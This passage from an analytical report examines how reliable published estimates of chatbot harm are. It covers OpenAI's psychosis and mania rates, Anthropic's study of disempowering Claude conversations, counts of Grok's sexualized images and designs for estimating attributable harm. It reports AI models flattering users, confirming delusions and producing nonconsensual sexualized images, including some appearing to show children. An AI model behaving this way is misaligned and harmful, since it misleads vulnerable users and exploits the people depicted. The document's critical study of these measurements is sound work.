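With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.05% (one in 2,000 unaffected users), the measured 0.07% would correspond to a true prevalence of about 0.025%. That is 200,000 people instead of 560,000, and about seven in ten flagged users would be false positives. The same error rates would lower the figure for suicidal planning only from 1.2 million to 1 million, because that category is more common. The false positive rate for psychosis or mania can't be higher than about 0.07%, because at any higher rate the system would have flagged more users than it did, even if nobody was affected.

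Errors in classifying messages could also distort the number of users more than the number of messages. If the system wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, false flags would make up only a tenth of the 0.01% of messages that OpenAI associates with psychosis or mania. But they would be scattered across many people, while real signs tend to come in several messages from the same person. The average user sent about 26 messages a week in July 2025, so if one flag were enough to count a user, about 0.026% of all users would be counted by mistake, which is more than a third of the reported 0.07%.

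Sampling error is probably a smaller problem. If OpenAI examined a random million users and flagged 700, the 95% interval would extend about 7% on either side of the estimate. With 100,000 users it would extend about 23%. Both margins are much smaller than the differences in the table.

### Applying the 2025 rate to a larger service

The rates from October 2025 become less reliable over time. Applied to 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, they would give 840,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with indicators of suicidal planning. Those totals assume that the 400 million additional users resemble the first 800 million. The total for psychosis or mania would be 700,000 if the additional users showed signs half as often as the first 800 million, and 1.12 million if they showed them twice as often.

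The calculation also assumes that the earlier users keep writing about the same things, and that the detection system makes mistakes at the same rates on new topics and languages. Changes to ChatGPT could matter too, because its responses may affect whether a distressed person returns the following week.

A new estimate from OpenAI would remove the need for most of these assumptions, but it might not show a trend. OpenAI cautions that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools change. It could address this by running the old and new tools on the same conversations for a while, as Pinterest does when it updates its risk model.

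### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured how often conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, could leave users with less control over their own beliefs and choices. They were from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". In reality distortion, the chatbot could give the user false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, users leave moral judgments to the chatbot, and in action distortion they leave it personal decisions or actions that involve their values.

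The researchers drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users showed malicious intent, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each for the three kinds of potential, on a scale from none to severe. A severe rating for reality distortion means, for instance, that Claude confirmed a delusion or gave the user fabricated information.

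Anthropic reports severe reality distortion potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe value judgment distortion potential in 1 in 2,100, and severe action distortion potential in 1 in 6,000. The first rate is 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations in the sample. With random selection, its sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points either way.

This 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania measure different things, though they are almost identical. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone, whether or not that person was ill. The share of users affected is also unknown. If every user held ten conversations a week, it could range from 0.076%, if all ten of each affected user's conversations were severe cases, to 0.76%, if only one was.

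### How well the researchers checked the ratings

The sampling error doesn't include the two models' mistakes. To measure these, one person rated 50 English conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of potential and four for factors that may make them more dangerous, such as the user's vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5's rating matched the person's in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%.

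These results are too few to support a count of rare cases. Among the 110,233 conversations that passed the screening, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 1,100 wrong ratings of severe reality distortion, nearly as many as the researchers found. A test of 50 conversations can't rule out that rate. Even if none of the 50 had been severe and the model had made no mistakes, the false positive rate could still be up to 6% by the rule of three.

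A model rating that differs from the human rating by only one level can also be a serious error. The sample contained about 6,000 conversations rated as having moderate reality distortion potential, more than five times the number rated severe. If the model had rated a tenth of the moderate ones one level too low, the true number of severe cases would be about 50% higher than the model's count.

The screening probably makes the estimate slightly too low. Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 other conversations and found that the small model discarded 11.7% of those that the larger one rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential. If it missed severe reality distortion at the same rate in the main sample, correcting for this would raise the estimated prevalence from 0.076% to 0.086%.

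Both checks used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Rating a conversation shares its text with Anthropic, so nobody had to read one without permission. However, the small model passed 21.6% of the rated conversations and only 7.35% of the random ones, so the two groups differ, and error rates from one may not apply to the other.

One kind of false positive appeared only in the full sample. The model's agreement with human ratings had been among the highest on the scale for treating the AI as an authority. But the researchers then examined 539 conversations that the model had rated moderate or severe on this scale. In the second most common type, users had reversed the roles, making the AI address them as "Master" or act as a servant.

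Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted false beliefs or acted on them, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. They consider this a likely lower bound, since people may not return to the chatbot to report what happened. They also argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have found many more cases. But the classifier searched only the roughly 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, so if it wrongly flagged one in ten, that would account for all 720. The researchers had refined its instructions on a handful of genuine examples, which cannot establish that most of the 720 are real.

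They acknowledge the limits of their labels and advise against treating the results as "high-precision estimates or definitive quantification". The evidence that such conversations exist is stronger than the evidence for their exact number.

### The most serious conversations

The researchers had a language model summarize each conversation, group similar summaries and describe each group, so that they could learn what the conversations contained without reading them. One group of severe cases involved users who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Claude treated glitches and coincidences as proof and used words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, it agreed with users who said they were prophets or gods. Other groups involved dangerous medical claims, including HIV denial.

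In some severe cases of value judgment distortion, Claude declared users' partners abusive or narcissistic based only on the user's account. In some cases of action distortion, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to, sent Claude's messages almost unchanged and came back for the next one. Some of the moderate cases fit the definition less well. In one group of about 50 conversations, users asked for complete news articles for online platforms, written to evade AI detectors. This may harm readers, but it is hard to see how it takes control away from the users.

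The groups show what kinds of failure occurred, but the researchers also used them to estimate how common different mechanisms were. They classified 132 group descriptions, each covering about 55 conversations on average, and concluded that reality distortion usually came from Claude flattering users or agreeing with them, and rarely from outright invention. If a description mentioned two mechanisms, they counted both for the whole group, even if each occurred in only some of its conversations.

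Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because the instructions for writing them favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. The warning concerns a later version of the tool than the one Sharma and colleagues used. Such exaggeration would not affect the 0.076%, which comes from the separate ratings.

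### A rise among the conversations users rated

Sharma and colleagues also report that moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not draw random samples from earlier months. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer.

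In its summary of the study, Anthropic says that the rate of potentially disempowering conversations is increasing over time. The data support this only for conversations that users rated. A better model could raise that rate even if these problems occurred just as often. Suppose users rate 100,000 conversations in a month and 3,000 have disempowerment potential. If the next model makes fewer simple mistakes and users submit 40,000 fewer ratings about them, the same 3,000 conversations will make up 5% of rated conversations instead of 3%.

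The researchers acknowledge this possibility. They also found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain the whole rise. The increase began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but developed over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the only cause. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

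For late 2025, Anthropic could compare rated conversations with random ones and calculate how much more often the rated ones have disempowerment potential. Using that ratio to correct earlier months would assume that it had not changed, and Anthropic no longer has the ordinary conversations needed to check this. In future, Anthropic could get a reliable trend by taking small random samples every month, assessing them immediately and keeping only the results.

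### From Claude to other chatbots

Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rates, about 76,000 of these would have severe reality distortion potential, and 300,000 would involve severely vulnerable users. They call 100 million a conservative assumption, given ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

The larger assumption is that ChatGPT would have the same rates as Claude, although the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between companies. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. ChatGPT's users discuss a different mix of topics, which could change the overall rate. For example, if the rate were 8% for relationships and 0.5% for everything else, raising the share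 of relationship conversations from 5% to 15% would almost double the overall rate, from 0.88% to 1.63%. The two chatbots might also respond differently to the same user.

### Conversations missing from the logs

Even for Claude, the random sample covers only consumer conversations. It leaves out products that other companies build on Claude through its programming interface. A companion app built this way could have many more emotional conversations than Claude's own website, and the estimate would include none of them. The sample also leaves out business accounts, where employees may discuss private problems, though probably less often.

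Companies also differ in how they treat deleted conversations and users who opt out of data sharing, and the effect on an estimate depends on who deletes or opts out. Someone ashamed of a conversation about suicide may delete it, and someone who believes that intelligence services are watching may refuse to share data. If a log lacked a tenth of all conversations and the missing ones were severe cases five times as often as the rest, the true prevalence would be 40% higher than the measured one. As with volunteered conversations, the fivefold ratio would have to come from outside the log.

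The researchers deliberately screened out conversations with malicious intent, because they did not think Claude should empower users to pursue harmful goals. This makes sense for a study of disempowerment, but anyone totaling all harmful conversations would have to count those cases separately.

### Who can check the figures

The day after OpenAI's announcement, its former safety researcher Steven Adler argued in a *New York Times* essay that the company was not doing enough about users' mental health crises, according to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*. Santa Clara University notes that he had also called for more disclosure from technology companies. Georgetown Law (2025) objected to occasional blog posts based on measures the company picks itself, and asked for real-time safety data, consistent criteria and figures that show the public whether harms are declining.

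Publishing more figures would show a trend but not whether the labels were right. Sharma and colleagues also published their instructions to the models. Another company can apply them to its own logs, and outsiders can try them on a public collection such as WildChat and compare the results with their own judgments. That would measure error rates only on WildChat, and the rates may differ for Claude, whose users write about different things. The paper's acceptance at the machine-learning conference ICML gives some assurance about the method but not about the individual labels, since no human had read the conversations in the main sample.

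In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a trial in which outside researchers studied its usage data. Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR each wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only categories, descriptions and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not stop the researchers from publishing unwelcome findings. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously allowed public independent studies of its own usage data.

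The three groups studied how people work with AI, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves, not how often it causes harm, but the trial revealed obstacles to checking a harm estimate. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had distorted them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about harm from questions that require Claude to name a problem in every conversation, because Claude will then report one even where nothing went wrong.

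Rare harms could disappear from such data. The tool drops any category with too few conversations or users, and a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times among 250,000. Anthropic plans to raise these minimums substantially to protect privacy. It also removed or altered categories that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations it reviewed in each study. Researchers at Imperial College London looked for ways to identify users from the published data and found none, but nobody carried out a similar test of whether Claude had labelled the conversations correctly.

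In a stronger check, people outside the company would label a random sample of conversations, including some that the classifier did not flag. The company could ask randomly chosen users for permission and let experts read the conversations of those who agreed, under strict confidentiality. The experts' labels would give the classifier's error rates on ordinary use instead of on WildChat or rated conversations. Some users would refuse, perhaps more often if their conversations were distressing, so the company would have to publish how many people it asked and how many agreed.

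## Competing counts of Grok's sexualized images

Several outside groups could count the sexualized images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because Grok posted them publicly on the social network X. Users there can ask Grok's account to alter a photo, and it replies with the result. In late December 2025, after X introduced a one-click editing feature, users sent Grok a large number of requests to put women and children in bikinis or remove their clothes. X limited the feature to paying users around 9 January 2026.

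The highest estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate. It estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* article published the same day, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Earlier that month, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), written for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them.

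| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images labelled | 20,000, drawn at random | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, with no filter on content |
| What counted | Photorealistic people in sexual situations, underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or sexual fluids | Sexualized images of women | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
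| Labelling | AI model, with a manual check of child images | Two AI models, with a manual check of a selection | AI model, with a manual check of 100 images |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| All images in the period | 4.6 million | 4.4 million | Not estimated |
| Scaled-up total | 3,002,712 | 1.8 million | None |

### Where the images came from

CCDH says its 20,000 images were a random sample of the 4.6 million that Grok's image feature produced in the period. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) specifies that these images were posted publicly on X, and Techlusive's *Grok image output raises alarm* (2026) attributes the total to publicly available data. CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images in the sample and estimated 3,002,712 overall. Each sampled image therefore represents about 231 images, so the unrounded total for all images must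 have been about 4.62 million.

The random draw justifies that weight only if CCDH drew from a list of all 4.62 million images, and its list may have left out deleted posts. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, only 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. A sample collected that late would have missed many of the most serious cases.

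The *Times* article can be used to check CCDH's total. Conger and colleagues used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and counted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January. Grok had posted 311,762 in the previous nine days. CCDH's period also includes 29 and 30 December, and its total is at most 220,000 higher, which is compatible with Tweet Binder's count for the earlier days. The agreement would be weaker evidence if CCDH also got its total from Tweet Binder, because any gap in the data would affect both totals. Engadget's reporter heard that many such services have reliable data because they use X's programming interface.

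Conger and colleagues labelled about 12% of the images in their total but do not say how they chose them. If they chose at random, the sampling error would be only about 0.13 percentage points either way. But if sexualized images of women were 20% more likely than other images to be among the 525,000 they labelled, the true share would be about 37% instead of 41%, and their estimate of such images would fall to 1.6 million. The estimate also assumes that 31 December and 8 January resembled the week in between.

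Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that 8,500 users had requested, without filtering them by content. Bouchaud notes that the collection was not exhaustive and does not claim that the results apply beyond it.

### How much the sample could be off

Sampling error adds little uncertainty to CCDH's main figure of 3,002,712 sexualized images. The sample had 12,995 sexualized images among 20,000, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million, so the last five digits of the figure are not meaningful.

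The figure for children is much less certain because it comes from only 101 images. An exact interval for that count runs from about 82 to 123, which scales up to between 19,000 and 28,000 images. Both intervals are calculated from CCDH's published counts, but CCDH did not report them.

### What an F1 score of 95% allows

CCDH reports that the AI tool it used to find sexualized images had an F1 score of 95%. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies the tool as GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged images that are truly sexualized, with recall, the share of sexualized images that the tool flags:

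F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Swapping precision and recall leaves the score unchanged, but it changes the total:

true number = flagged number × precision ÷ recall

Low precision makes the flagged number too high, and low recall makes it too low. An F1 score of 95% is compatible with either. The table applies three possibilities to CCDH's sample.

| The tool's mistakes | Precision | Recall | Truly sexualized images in the sample | Scaled-up total |
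|---|---|---|---|---|
| All false positives | 90.5% | 100% | 11,757 | 2.72 million |
| Equal numbers of both kinds | 95% | 95% | 12,995 | 3.00 million |
| All missed images | 100% | 90.5% | 14,363 | 3.32 million |

With labelling error alone, the total could therefore be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.3 million, again by arithmetic on CCDH's figures. This range is ten times as wide as the one for sampling error. Knowing precision and recall separately would show which end is closer to the true total.

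If the F1 score is a fraction F, the true number lies between F/(2 − F) and (2 − F)/F times the flagged number. An F1 score of 99% would have narrowed the range to 2.94–3.06 million.

These limits may not hold if the test that produced the score contained a different share of sexualized images, because the F1 score does not count harmless images that the tool correctly leaves unflagged. In the first row of the table, the tool wrongly flags 1,238 of the 8,243 harmless images (15%), but the F1 score is still 95% because sexualized images are so common.

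Such a tool would have done much worse two weeks later. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief, reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. If 10% of images were sexualized and the tool still wrongly flagged 15% of the rest, it would estimate the share at 23.5%, and its F1 score would drop to about 60%.

Bouchaud reports that a manual check of 100 images confirmed the percentages from the AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A check of 100 randomly chosen images can confirm a share near 53% only to within about ten percentage points.

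### Images of children

The F1 score does not measure the accuracy of the figure for children. For that figure, CCDH used an AI-assisted process to find possible cases, then had people check whether the person shown was clearly under 18. This check can't recover images that the AI missed. If the process found four out of five of the sexualized images of children in the sample, the sample would have contained about 126 of them, and the estimated total would be 29,000 instead of 23,000.

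In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson described the whole sample as "manually reviewed". But CCDH describes the counts in its table as "based on AI-assisted analysis", and mentions manual review in its report only for the images of children. If people had checked all 20,000 images, the tool's F1 score would not matter.

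The 23,000 figure also depends on CCDH's definition, which covers only photorealistic images. It excludes about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children that Red Hot Cyber mentions. Each image in the sample represents 231 images, so the 9,900 estimate corresponds to only about 43 sampled images.

Bouchaud's model classified people in 2% of images as 18 or younger, and most of these people were not in minimal attire. A manual check of this group found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of all images. CCDH's share was 0.5%, more than three times as high. Differences in definitions and dates could explain the gap, which is too large to be random variation. Bouchaud's 30 images do not include boys or fully dressed children in sexual poses.

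### Why the percentages differ

Different dates can explain very little of the 24-percentage-point gap between CCDH's 65% and the *Times* figure of 41%. The two additional days in CCDH's period account for less than 5% of its images, so even if all or none of the images from those days were sexualized, the sexualized share for the other nine days would be between 63% and 68%.

Counting only women explains more of the gap. In Bouchaud's collection, women appeared in 81% of the images with people in minimal attire. If the same percentage applied to CCDH's sexualized images, about 2.4 million of them, or 53% of all images, would show women. That would account for about half of the gap.

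The other 12 points or so probably reflect how each group decided what was sexual. CCDH counted any photorealistic person in swimwear. Conger and colleagues used one model to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, and they call their estimate conservative. Mistakes by any of the AI models could also have contributed. Labelling the same few thousand images by both methods would show how much each difference matters.

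Bouchaud's results imply that about 43% of images showed women in minimal attire, close to the *Times* figure of 41%. But the agreement may partly be a coincidence, because half of the period Bouchaud studied was before 29 December, when CCDH says the feature's popularity surged, and because minimal attire is not the same as sexualized content.

Press reports often combined the two totals. heise online's *Analyses* reported between 1.8 and 3 million sexualized deepfakes, as if the totals were the lower and upper limits of one estimate, although they count different things. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* attributed a figure of almost two million images of women to CCDH, whose results table has no separate figure for women.

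### Counts by the minute and the hour

Other counts covered a day or less. The table converts them to rates per minute and adds the averages from the two large estimates.

| What was counted | When | Per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks: nonconsensual sexualized images it observed | 31 December | about 1 |
| Reuters: requests to put women in bikinis | Ten minutes on 2 January | 10 |
| Another analysis: sexually suggestive or nudified images | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | 112 |
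| Conger and colleagues: sexualized images of women | Average for nine days | 139 |
| CCDH: sexualized images of anyone | Average for eleven days | 190 |

Copyleaks, which makes AI detection software, reported the lowest rate. It called its estimate conservative and applied it only to the "observed image stream", according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The news report *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* says that the company browsed Grok's photo feed for altered images of seemingly real women with no clear sign of consent, and that X sometimes limits how far users can scroll through such feeds. Copyleaks therefore used a narrower definition than CCDH and may have seen only a small part of what Grok posted that day.

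Reuters found 102 attempts in the ten minutes it reviewed. It counted requests, some of which Grok may have refused, and one request can lead to several images. The 24-hour analysis gave a rate of 6,700 images an hour. It covered a full day, so differences between day and night don't distort it, but it can't show how much the rate varied from day to day.

Extending the short counts to CCDH's eleven days would give about 16,000 images at the Copyleaks rate, 160,000 requests at the Reuters rate and 1.8 million images at the rate from the 24-hour analysis. The last figure happens to match the *Times* estimate, but it covers two more days than that estimate and is not limited to images of women.

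### Consent and images outside X

CCDH did not collect the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell whether an image altered a photo of a real person or showed an invented one, whether the original was already sexualized, or whether the person had consented. Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. If it was photorealistic, it would count as sexualized under CCDH's definition, although he evidently did not object to it.

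AI Forensics came closer to measuring consent. Its policy brief states that 95% of mentions of Grok were replies to other people's posts and that users made sexualized versions of women's photos without the women's consent. The brief describes the data as 50,000 posts asking for images, but Bouchaud's original report describes them as 50,000 mentions of Grok for any purpose, at least a quarter of which asked for images. The 95% includes replies that only asked Grok a question, so it is not the share of sexualized images made without consent.

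Estimating the nonconsensual share would require a random sample of images with their prompts and original photos. Reviewers could often see whether someone had altered another user's picture, but they could not see permission given in private. If 80% of CCDH's 3 million images were nonconsensual, the total would be 2.4 million.

The estimates also leave out images that users made on Grok's website or app and did not post on X. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, making it far more explicit than most of what Grok posted on X. In June 2026, IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* that *WIRED* had found dozens of sexualized nonconsensual images and videos among hundreds of public links to Grok's website.

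Neither collection can be used to estimate a total, and nobody outside the company knows how many private images there are. CCDH's 3 million could therefore be a small part of all the sexualized images Grok made.

### Challenges and official use

Few people have publicly questioned the estimates. Engadget advised some caution about CCDH's estimate because an AI tool labelled the images. X and xAI did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment. Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This does not contradict CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images of children, which includes children in swimwear.

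CCDH is also not a neutral party, since it campaigns for stricter control of online platforms and Musk sued it in 2023 over an earlier study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. CCDH's lack of neutrality is a reason for other researchers to check its sample and labels, but it isn't evidence that the numbers are wrong.

Officials have used the figures anyway. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) reports that Virginia's complaint cites CCDH's estimates of 3 million and 23,000. xAI, by then renamed and part of SpaceX, responded that it had acted promptly to tighten protections, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

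Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation it can prove. CCDH's estimate supports the claim that the problem was widespread, but it can't establish the number of violations, because it covers users everywhere and because the violations concern how the companies treated consumers, so they don't correspond one to one with images.

Some later accounts also changed what the numbers mean. An entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), calls all 3 million images nonconsensual, although CCDH had not measured consent. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns against treating information in the monitor as its official view.

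*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites CCDH for "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's figure is an estimate whose 95% interval starts at about 19,000, so it is not a minimum. The figure also counts sexualized images under a definition that includes ordinary swimwear, and many of them may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

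## From counts of conversations to amounts of harm

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 3 million images weights every image equally, although hardly anyone may have noticed one of them while another may have reached all of a teenager's classmates. Companies' counts of flagged users and conversations have the same limitation.

To turn such a count into an amount of harm, an analyst still has to find out how many people came to harm, how many of them would have come to the same harm without the chatbot's reply, and how serious each harm was. Suppose the 1,450 conversations with bad responses on the invented service involved 1,200 people. If between 5% and 20% of them came to harm, and the replies caused between 20% and 80% of those cases, then the replies harmed between 12 and 192 people. Reading every conversation in the log would not narrow this range, because the log usually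 doesn't show what happened to people afterwards and never shows what would have happened without the reply.

### What would have happened anyway

Epidemiologists call the harm that an exposure adds attributable harm:

attributable harm = number exposed × (risk with the system − risk without it)

Both risks are for the same people, the chatbot's users. The second is the risk they would have faced without the chatbot, which nobody can observe directly.

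OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania is relevant only to the first risk. The table shows the formula's results for 800 million users, assuming the estimate is correct and using invented values for the second risk.

| Risk without ChatGPT | Attributable cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 560,000 |
| 0.06% | 80,000 |
| 0.07% | 0 |
| 0.08% | −80,000 |

In the third row, everyone in crisis would have been in crisis without ChatGPT. In the last row, ChatGPT prevents more crises than it causes. OpenAI's logs would look the same in all four cases.

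The general population's risk is a poor substitute for the second risk, because people who confide in a chatbot may have been more troubled than average to begin with. Comparing the present with the years before chatbots doesn't work either if the risk was already changing. A study of 12.2 million people in Ontario, summarized in HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026), found that new diagnoses of psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't explain most of that rise. If the trend continued for the same reasons, anyone who compared the years before and after ChatGPT's release would wrongly attribute the later increase to chatbots.

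The analyst also has to define "without the system." Without ChatGPT, some users would talk to a friend or a doctor, and others would use a different chatbot, whose responses might be better or worse for them.

### Designs that could supply the second risk

A company could randomly assign users to different versions of its product. The groups would then differ only by chance and by the version they used, so a difference in outcomes would show the effect of the change. Detecting rare harms requires large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in risk from 0.07% to 0.14%, the company would need about 34,000 users in each group. An increase from 0.07% to 0.08% would require about 1.2 million in each, which is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

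Such an experiment compares two versions of the chatbot. If the risk were 0.08% with the old version and 0.07% with the new one, the update would prevent 80,000 cases among 800 million users. The company still wouldn't know how many of the remaining 560,000 people would have been in crisis without any chatbot. It would have to withhold the chatbot from some people to find out.

A staggered release can provide a comparison group without permanently withholding the system from anyone. Suppose a chatbot reaches region A in January and region B in July. In the first half of the year, psychiatric admissions rise from 100 to 130 per 100,000 people in region A and from 90 to 110 in region B. Subtracting region B's increase of 20 from region A's increase of 30 leaves 10 admissions per 100,000 that the chatbot may have caused, or 500 in a region of five million people. This assumes that, without the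 chatbot, admissions would have risen as much in region A as in region B. The assumption would be doubtful if the company had launched first where demand was strongest, but choosing the order at random would make it more plausible.

Either design works better with outcomes recorded outside the chatbot. If a new version discouraged people from discussing suicide, the company would flag fewer conversations even if nobody was safer. Health records linked to data on chatbot use would include hospital admissions and deaths that never appear in a chat log. They would also cover people who don't use chatbots, although an analyst would have to account for other differences between users and non-users.

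### Trials and comparisons of chatbot users

Several recent trials have used random assignment. For example, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to a text version or one of two voice versions, and to one of three kinds of topic. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialized less. The researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because no group went without a chatbot.

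People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, even after the researchers accounted for participants' loneliness at the start. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone who went through a breakup during the study might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

Another trial did include a group without a chatbot. It randomly assigned 183 people to talk to an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships compared with the games.

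For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. The month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The researchers also randomly varied how much the model behaved like a friend. When conversations ended, participants were sadder by about six percentage points if the model had sought a relationship than if it had avoided one.

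These trials can detect changes in averages, but they are too small to estimate the risk of a rare crisis. If 0.07% of people have signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a group of 2,028 would contain one or two such people. Average well-being could also improve even if a chatbot triggered psychosis in one person, provided it made 999 others slightly happier. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants continuously to protect them, so the risk in ordinary use could be higher than in their trial.

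Observational studies can follow people who use chatbots for their own reasons, but such studies need stronger assumptions. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about their Replika, a companion chatbot. They compared these people with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants and people who did not post about AI assistants, matching them on earlier activity and language. Replika users' posts came to include more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. But posts are not diagnoses, and matching cannot account for events people never mentioned. For example, a bereavement could lead someone both to try Replika and to write about loneliness.

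Yuan and colleagues consider random assignment impractical and unethical for companion chatbots, because people choose them for personal reasons. The trials show that random assignment is possible for some volunteers over a few weeks, but it would be much harder to justify for years, or for people already at risk of psychosis.

Longer studies tend to lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 took part. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout, but it depends on assumptions about why people left, and those in the worst condition may have been among the missing. The study also had no comparison group of people who had never used the service.

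### Patients whose records mention chatbots

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched psychiatric records for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost's *New research links use of ChatGPT to worsened psychiatric symptoms* reports that delusions had worsened in 11 of them. In six cases, the chatbot seemed to worsen suicidal thoughts or the patient had asked it about methods of self-injury. Five patients had used chatbots to fixate on counting calories, which worsened their eating disorders.

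The researchers searched the records of about 54,000 patients, but dividing 38 by 54,000 does not give the risk from using a chatbot, because a record mentions chatbots only if the subject came up and a clinician wrote it down. Many patients may have used one without any mention in their notes, and some of them may have been harmed.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* used a similar method at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. The researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and judged whether chatbot use had made each patient's psychosis worse. This method can show how chatbots become involved in psychosis, but not how much more common psychosis is among chatbot users. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language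 models, concludes that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

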